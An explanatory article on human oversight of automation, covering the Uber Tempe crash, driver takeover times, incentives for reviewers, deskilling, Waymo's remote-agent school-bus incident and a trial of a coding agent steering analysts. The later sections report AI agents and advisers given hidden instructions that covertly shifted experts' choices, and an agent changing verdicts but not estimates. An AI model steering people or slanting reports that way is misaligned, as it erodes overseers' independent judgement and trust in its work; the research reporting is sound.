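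Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how an expert's accuracy changes over time and adjusts when it defers to the expert accordingly. It can also use the expert's recent right and wrong answers. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each working day. The system raised the average score from 0.79 to 0.84, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller, because the researchers exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make differences between methods easier to see.

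They also replayed the real answers of three people who had sorted ordinary photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could easily be due to chance. In a simulation based on the same three people, most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline, and removing all feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. This is encouraging for breast screening, where feedback on a missed cancer may take two years to arrive. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses such a pattern by modelling accuracy as a function of how much work the person has already done.

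Feedback matters more when an expert departs from their usual pattern, but the system receives the expert's answers only for cases it defers. If it classifies a radiologist as tired and stops sending her scans, it gets no data to show when she has recovered. This is another form of the selective labels problem. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring cases to check the expert's performance, though in medicine this could mean sending a patient to the reader the system rates as worse. Test scans with known answers would avoid that risk and give immediate feedback, and a hospital could also give the radiologist a break.

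A similar problem can arise before the system has learned how to use an expert. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. A simple correction would make its forecasts useful. But while the system is still learning that correction, the results look poor, so it may stop consulting the model and never learn how useful it could be. They propose that the system keep consulting sources that might still prove useful, although this wastes some queries early on.

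## The safety driver in Tempe and the problem of taking over

A radiologist who receives a deferred scan knows that someone wants her opinion, and she has time to think. A safety driver in a self-driving test car must notice for herself when a system that nearly always drives correctly is about to fail, then take manual control without that time to think.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

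### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph on a dry road with street lights. About six seconds before the impact, the driver looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. Less than half a second later, the car's radar detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
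|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

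The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions. Detecting sideways movement takes at least two positions, so after each change she appeared to be standing still. When the software classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane for long enough, it assumed she would travel along that lane. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect this.

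With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in such cases, so that the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. But the car did not alert the driver when that second began. It did so only 0.2 seconds before the impact, as it started to plan a gentle slowdown. The design did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

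The driver looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

In the dashboard video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the crash. Investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much better there than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer in the same car could see a stand-in pedestrian when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

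The car's sensors had tracked an object for more than five seconds, but the software could not determine what it was or where it was going. The driver could have seen both at a glance, but she was not looking. The changing classifications were a sign that the software was failing to identify the object, and the car did not alert her to this. Alerting her to every unstable classification would probably have caused many false alarms, which Uber was trying to avoid.

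### Responding to an alert and noticing without one

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the driver that its system was disengaging. She took manual control three seconds later, even though her phone was already streaming the show. She only had to hear that alert to respond to it, but to prevent the crash she had to be watching the road at the right moment, without any cue to look up.

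One successful takeover proves little, but it fits a long line of research. *Ironies of Automation*, the 1983 paper in which Bainbridge wrote of the monitor's "impossible task", drew on experiments in which people watched for rare signals. Even highly motivated people could not keep up an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm should watch for rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

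The half-hour limit does not explain the Tempe crash very well, because the driver's phone was streaming before the car reached a public road. The NTSB blamed automation complacency, the poor monitoring that develops when a system rarely fails. The driver had completed this test route 73 times with the system driving. On the night of the crash, she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

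She was not the only safety driver to break Uber's phone rules. Uber caught 18 drivers doing so between April 2017 and February 2018, although it checked the videos infrequently and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Her phone use may therefore not have been just the ordinary misuse that also happens in cars with no automation.

Bainbridge argued that even an attentive monitor is badly prepared to take over. People who control a process by hand keep in mind what it has just done and what it is likely to do next. Some operators of industrial plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge. A monitor who has to take over suddenly must act without it, after something has already gone wrong, and with manual skills that may have faded from lack of use. Automation removes the easy parts of the job and leaves people the parts they are least prepared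 for. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most training for their operators.

Bainbridge thought the response to a failure that unfolds within seconds had to be automatic. If engineers could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. Uber instead suppressed automatic braking for a second and relied on the driver.

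### Decisions the investigators criticised

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's "inadequate safety culture", the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking would have avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But when the British organisation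 Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track, a standard car of the same model also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber had put two people in each test car. In autumn 2017 it removed the second person, who had recorded unusual events on a laptop, so that it could run more cars. The remaining driver had to record these events as well as watch the road, with nobody beside her who might have noticed the woman or the phone. A camera in the car filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash.

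When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had brought back the second person and kept Volvo's safety systems running. It had also stopped suppressing emergency braking and installed a camera system that chimed and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber already knew about that failure, though, and the second person and the camera may matter more because they could also help with failures that nobody has foreseen.

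### How long a takeover takes

Some cars allow the driver to stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over. Engineers call this conditional automation, or Level 3. Responding to a signal is easier than noticing a failure, but the driver gets a signal only if the software detects that it can't handle the situation. In Tempe, the software registered no emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

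Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeover requests. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In an earlier analysis they cite, the average was 2.72 seconds, but individual study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and more than 850 metres in 25.7 seconds.

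Other activities make less difference than one might expect. The table gives average takeover times, in seconds, from one of the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed.

| Traffic | Younger drivers, no other task | Younger drivers, on the phone | Older drivers, no other task | Older drivers, on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
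| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

On average, a phone conversation added about 0.15 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, while heavy traffic added nearly a second compared with light traffic. In another study, people watching a video took over in about two seconds when an urgent alert sounded, flashed or vibrated.

This does not make it safe to watch videos. Takeover time is measured only until the driver first turns the wheel or presses the brake, which can happen before they understand what is going on. In one experiment, drivers understood the situation poorly even with seven seconds' notice. Participants in takeover experiments may also expect a request, unlike someone who has used the system for months without one. And because the timing starts with a request, it doesn't measure how long a driver takes to notice a failure when no request comes, as in Tempe.

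Researchers have recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds' notice before they must take over. Liang and colleagues calculate that these recommendations leave an average of about six seconds after a typical driver has started to steer or brake. Drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, so more notice is not always better. The reviewers would prefer cars to adjust the notice to the driver and the road, but this requires reliably predicting how long each driver will take to respond.

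United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets rules for cars that drive themselves in a lane and may ask the driver to take over. The car must monitor whether the driver is available. If the driver does not respond to a request, the car must stop, but it normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins stopping. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. German authorities approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not for the slowest, so the car needs to be able to stop without them.

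### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

Employers can try to keep overseers alert by paying them for good results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school found that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a company pays reviewers a bonus for every correct final answer. A careful check costs the reviewer effort worth $0.50 and catches any mistake the AI has made. A reviewer who approves everything without looking still earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. Checking therefore increases the chance of a bonus only by the AI's error rate, which gives:

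smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile = cost of checking ÷ AI's error rate

Suppose also that each uncaught error costs the company $1,000.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct answer | Average loss prevented per check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $100 |
| 1% | $50 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $1 |

If reviewers check everything, every final answer is correct and the company pays the bonus every time. At an error rate of 1%, it pays $50 to prevent an average loss of $10. Checking is worthwhile in principle even at an error rate of 0.1%, because $0.50 of effort prevents a loss of $1, but rewarding correct answers is too expensive a way to get reviewers to check.

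*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on how accurate the final answers are, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. A more complicated payment rule may at best slow the growth. The proof assumes that the company cannot fine reviewers for mistakes and that reviewers care only about money and effort. Many doctors and safety drivers also care about doing the job well, so the result is better read as a warning about incentives than as a prediction that everybody will stop checking.

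Some evidence suggests that people do respond this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. A formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, implies that a better algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions because people put in less effort.

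According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, companies may respond by accepting occasional AI failures or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A more attractive option is an AI with predictable weaknesses, because people then know when to check.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and each catch earns $10, a careful check earns an average of $0.50, which makes it worth the effort however rarely the AI errs on its own. Reviewers must not be able to tell the planted errors from real ones. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing a system's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. That worry is less serious in this scheme because reviewers know that some errors are tests.

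A company can't test a safety driver's attention by putting real pedestrians in front of a moving car, but it can watch whether the driver is looking at the road. Yin and colleagues' model assumes that employers cannot see how much effort people make, but Uber could have seen it through the camera pointed at its driver.

### Colonoscopy after AI

People who practise a skill less because a machine helps them may become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

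The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after it arrived. The doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed to the drop in the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust fully for why patients had come in, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them. In Science Media Centre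 España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned that factors other than AI might explain the result.

The harm to patients is unclear too. The number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). In randomised trials, using AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas by about 8 percentage points, so any loss of skill would matter mainly when the AI was unavailable.

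Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short time each shift. The Polish doctors practised much more than that, because their centres switched the AI on or off by date and they still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. If the AI did cause the drop, then either regular practice was not enough to protect their skills, or they kept their skills but searched less carefully because they were used to having help. A trial that introduced the AI at randomly chosen centres, and recorded where doctors looked when it was off, could help distinguish these explanations.

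## The robotaxi in Austin that asked a person and got a wrong answer

The safety driver in Tempe had to notice for herself that the software was failing. In Austin, Texas, a driverless car stopped correctly for a school bus and then sent a question about it to a person in another state. The person gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

The car belonged to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The NTSB, which also investigated the Tempe crash, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

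### Six vehicles pass a stopped bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, which hold out stop signs, were extended. The road had no divider, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. It was light and clear.

An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before the agent replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

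The preliminary findings do not explain why the car sent the question or why the agent answered "No", and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Some news coverage went further than these findings. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), suggests that the investigation is over.

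### What a remote agent sees and does

Remote assistance means that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice. Waymo's agents wait in a pool until a car's software sends a request, answer it, and return to the pool. They do not watch particular cars for mistakes.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, see a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and rewind to see what happened a moment earlier. A typical question is which lane a confusing row of traffic cones is meant to close. In harder cases the agent can suggest a path for the car to follow.

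Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey that the software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software usually resolves the question before then. It can also reject the advice. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

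Waymo's agents do not steer or brake. The closest Waymo comes to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained team prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

Waymo sums up this arrangement in the title of a 2026 blog post, *Advice, not control*. The engineer Phil Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that these agents are drivers "in a very real sense". The Austin agent could not operate the controls, but if the car was waiting only because the bus might have active signals, the answer "No" had much the same effect as permission to go.

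### The Senate inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles to ask about their remote workers. His office published the results in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Roughly half worked in the Philippines, and none of the other six companies used agents overseas. Waymo required its overseas agents to hold a local driving licence, but not an American one.

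The companies also reported typical one-way signal delays between car and agent, which ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. No federal standard limits the delay. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but delay matters much less for an agent who answers questions than for one who steers.

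Distance and delay don't explain the Austin incident very well. The agent was in Michigan, the car was standing still, and the stop arms stayed out throughout. A picture a quarter of a second old would have shown the same bus with the same signals.

More important, all seven companies refused to tell the inquiry how often their vehicles need help. Waymo also withheld its incident logs as confidential, and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software performs. That is partly right, because a cautious system might send many requests and still be very safe. It would be more useful to know how often agents answer wrongly and how often cars then act on the wrong answer. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the Austin answer was a rare mistake.

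Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the use of remote agents. He also said he was working on legislation.

### Violations with a different cause

Waymo cars had been illegally passing school buses since September 2025, and the company identified a software fault as the main cause. It explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December.

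Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

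Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations that autumn. In one, a student was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place, although some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and the company refused. By mid-January the count had reached 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

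On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number is confidential.

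Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A query does not establish that the fix failed, and the NTSB's separate investigation was also still open in November. It is therefore too early to say how many of the later violations, if any, involved a remote agent, other than the 12 January violation.

Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations for passing stopped school buses in the same school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers committed the vast majority. But there are far more human drivers than robotaxis, so the totals do not show who is safer. A fair comparison needs the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA requested that figure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter it sent to Waymo almost six weeks before the Austin incident. NHTSA also asked what part remote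 agents play when a car decides whether to pass a school bus.

### How one word replaced a cautious default

The car was doing the right thing before the agent answered. Without a reply, it might have waited until the bus drove away. Because it asked, a single mistaken word was apparently enough to make it leave a safe position for a dangerous one.

The agent may have had less evidence than the car. The car had approached the bus and stopped for it, while the agent joined partway through and looked at a screen. In the breast-screening design that asks an expert for a fact, a question is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to improve the decision. People may be better than software at making sense of an odd scene, such as a crash surrounded by police officers, but it is less clear that a person watching a video feed can better judge whether a light is flashing.

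The other traffic may also have misled the agent. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, and someone who saw them might reasonably have concluded that the signals were off.

The question's wording made the answer hard to interpret. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent could not see any signals, which would be a poor reason to drive on. The wording also gave the agent no indication of what the car would do next.

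The Senate report argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on Waymo's main safeguard, the car's ability to reject bad advice. McNamara's letter says the car refuses unsafe paths, as it did with the cyclist. That kind of check detects people and vehicles the car might hit. If the lane beside the bus was clear, a path past the bus could have passed the check and still broken the law, which requires drivers to stop because a child may step out suddenly.

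Alternatively, the car may have been about to move anyway, as cars with the recalled fault did, and the agent's answer may have made little difference. The order of events suggests that the car relied on the answer, but only its internal records could confirm this.

### Safer ways to ask

Several changes to the question might have prevented the mistake, but none of the companies or investigators has published a test of these changes.

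Waymo's agents can already look at video, but they have to find the important part quickly. The car could send the relevant evidence with its question, such as a close-up clip of the stop arms and lights. A clip is better than a still image, which might catch a flashing light between flashes. The request could also include the consequence of an answer, for example that the car will pass the bus if the agent answers "No". Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that its agents can see the car's planned actions. Showing the agent the software's own guess is riskier because of automation bias.

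**The agent should be able to answer "cannot tell".** The NTSB's findings do not list the agent's possible answers. If the only choices were "Yes" and "No", an unsure agent had to guess. The car should treat "cannot tell" as no reply and stay where it is. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, already plans for unanswered requests. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that the truck should then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

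Agents would also need to feel free to use this option. Waymo judges them on correctness and handling time and withdraws their certification when they make mistakes. An agent who expects a penalty for slow or unhelpful answers will be tempted to guess.

**The car should need stronger evidence to leave a safe position than to stay in it.** A needless wait wastes a little time, while passing a bus with active signals could kill a child. As with a bail judge who faces no extra blame, the highest acceptable risk depends on how bad each mistake is. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as a needless wait, the car should go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 1% (1 ÷ 101). Suppose that chance is 90% based on the car's sensors, and that agents correctly answer "No" for 99% of buses whose signals are off but wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses whose signals are on.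 By Bayes' rule, one "No" lowers the chance to about 15%, which is still about 15 times the limit for driving on.

**Ask a second person.** The value of a second opinion depends on whether the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

| Evidence | Chance that the signals are active |
|---|---|
| Car's sensors alone | 90% |
| One agent answers "No" | 15% |
| Two agents answer "No", and the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 8% |
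| Two agents answer "No", and their mistakes are independent | 0.4% |

Only the last row meets the 1% limit. If both agents look at the same unclear video, the second "No" adds little, and a system that treated it as independent would repeat the double-counting error of the radiologists reading chest X-rays. The second agent should see a different camera angle or a later clip, but not the first agent's answer.

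These numbers are invented, and a strict rule also has drawbacks, because stopping is not always safe. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a blackout in San Francisco during which hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. The software fault that led to the recall came from an attempt to keep cars from getting in the way. A car with an ambulance behind it needs a different limit from a car facing a school bus, which will usually drive off soon.

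Waymo could work out which limits make sense by measuring its agents' mistakes. It already trains them on recordings of real events. If it mixed recordings of stopped buses, with known answers, into their normal work, it would learn how often agents wrongly answer "No" and whether two agents tend to be wrong about the same bus.

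## Analysts whose AI agent takes a side

The question the Waymo car sent from Austin had a right answer, because the bus's signals were either active or not. Data analysts often face judgement calls, which are choices between options that are equally defensible given the evidence. For example, an analyst might measure a farm's productivity by crop per hectare or by crop per dollar spent. An AI agent can write the code for either measure. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

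Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what causes what.

### Five decisions and a coin

Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. Greenfields subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. Participants used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse the data, and then wrote a report with an estimate and a recommendation.

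Along the way, participants made four analytical choices. For each choice, and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, but to abandon it if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article from a German site about AI. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

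*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. The percentages in this table are made-up estimates of the programme's benefit, used to illustrate how each choice could move the result to the other side of the board's threshold.

| Choice | One option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop per hectare: 6% | Crop per dollar of operating costs: 2% |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment: 5% | Difference-in-differences: 2% |
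| Farms covered | Enrolled farms: 5% | All members: 2.6% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally: 4.2% | Farms count by production: 2.6% |

Suppose the advisers persuade farmers to buy more fertiliser. If the crop per hectare rises by 6% and costs rise by 4%, the crop per dollar rises by only about 2% (1.06 ÷ 1.04). The better measure depends on whether the cooperative is shorter of land or money.

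Levels adjustment compares the productivity of enrolled farms with that of other farms after allowing for recorded differences, such as size. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's productivity changed. Suppose enrolled farms had better managers from the start, but the records don't show this. Their productivity rises from 103 to 107, while other farms rise from 100 to 102. Comparing the final levels gives a benefit of about 5% (107 against 102), but comparing the changes gives about 2% (4 points minus 2). Comparing changes removes the better managers' initial advantage, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. If farmers tended to enrol after a bad harvest, their productivity would probably have recovered anyway, and this method would count that recovery as a benefit of the programme.

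The farms that enrolled may also have been those with the most to gain. If 40% of members enrolled and gained 5%, and the rest would gain 1%, the average for all members would be 2.6%. That average is relevant to the board's question about extending the service, but calculating it requires guessing how much farms that have never used the service would gain.

Finally, suppose small farms make up 80% of the members but grow only 40% of the crop. If small farms' harvests grow by 5% and large farms' by 1%, the average growth per farm is 4.2%, but the cooperative's total harvest grows by only 2.6%.

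### How often the analysts followed the agent

On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. At least 72% of the choices would therefore have been different if the coin toss had assigned the agent to the other side.

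Many participants may have had no opinion to give up. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the participant took a side, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. It is not very surprising that people accept a reasonable suggestion on a question they have not thought about.

Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, which made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch than those whose agent agreed. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument can be reasonable, but the argument each participant heard was chosen by coin flip, so an equally competent analyst with the same data could easily have ended up on the other side.

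IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069), but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to about 35 points. The side the agent took also seemed to make participants more willing to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, though this result was even less certain (23 points, p = 0.110).

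By that stage, the estimate may already reflect much of the agent's influence. The sides the agent had taken on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and had only 50 recommendations to test the prediction on. But it makes sense that an analyst whose estimate is 2% will usually tell the board to end the programme, whatever the agent then recommends.

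Afterwards, participants correctly recalled most of their decisions. Over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The others may not have been hiding anything, since an analyst justifying a method normally gives the reasons for it, not the name of whoever suggested it. People can also be wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued homes after seeing manipulated listing prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as they influenced the students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it. In either case, a reader of the Greenfields report could not tell which choices the analyst had really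 considered.

The trial had several weaknesses. It used one task with synthetic data, the participants were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started. They also told the agent to argue for one side, so its influence may be weaker in everyday use. Even then it would not be neutral, since it chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it wasn't assigned a side.

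### What goes wrong when no answer is wrong

Automation bias and under-reliance are usually easy to define, because one party is right and the other is wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that research on over-reliance generally assumes a right answer exists. In the emergency department example, the overseer's performance depended on how many of the system's 20 errors they caught. Analysts at Greenfields have no such errors to catch, and can produce a defensible report whether they accept every suggestion or reject them all.

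Measuring harm is easier when one option is better than the others. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional problems. The researchers designed each problem to have one best option and three worse ones, so they could count a shift toward a worse option as harm. Some advisers had a secret instruction to promote a worse option, which raised the share of people preferring it by up to 38 percentage points, but between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful.

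For judgement calls, the harm appears when many analysts lean the same way. Suppose ten teams independently make one of the Greenfields choices, and each is equally likely to pick either option. At least nine will agree only about 2% of the time. If they all use an agent that favours the same option, and each follows it 86% of the time, at least nine will agree about 58% of the time. A board that received ten matching reports would think the result was solid, even though most of the agreement came from the agent. Disagreement between the teams would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the answer depended on the method.

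The same problem affects review within an organisation. A manager who asks a second analyst to check the first one's report wants an independent opinion. If both analysts use the same agent, the second may find the first one's choices sensible because the agent persuaded them both with the same arguments. Looking for mistakes in the report will not reveal this shared influence, since the report may contain no mistakes. Herdağdelen and colleagues worry in particular about AI safety research, where AI systems could influence the judgements people make about them.

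An agent's leaning can also come from its user. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents given a prior belief tried different analyses from one another, then tended to choose those that fitted the belief, although nobody had asked for a particular result. An analyst who mentions a hunch at the start might receive what looks like independent support for it.

An AI agent can slant its written conclusion without changing its estimates. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had two agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, running each agent 20 times under each set of instructions. When the instructions told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, one of them, Claude Code, changed its verdicts but not its estimates. An overseer who read only the verdict would not see that the estimates had stayed the same.

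### The case for using the agent anyway

The agent also seems to have prevented many ordinary mistakes. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

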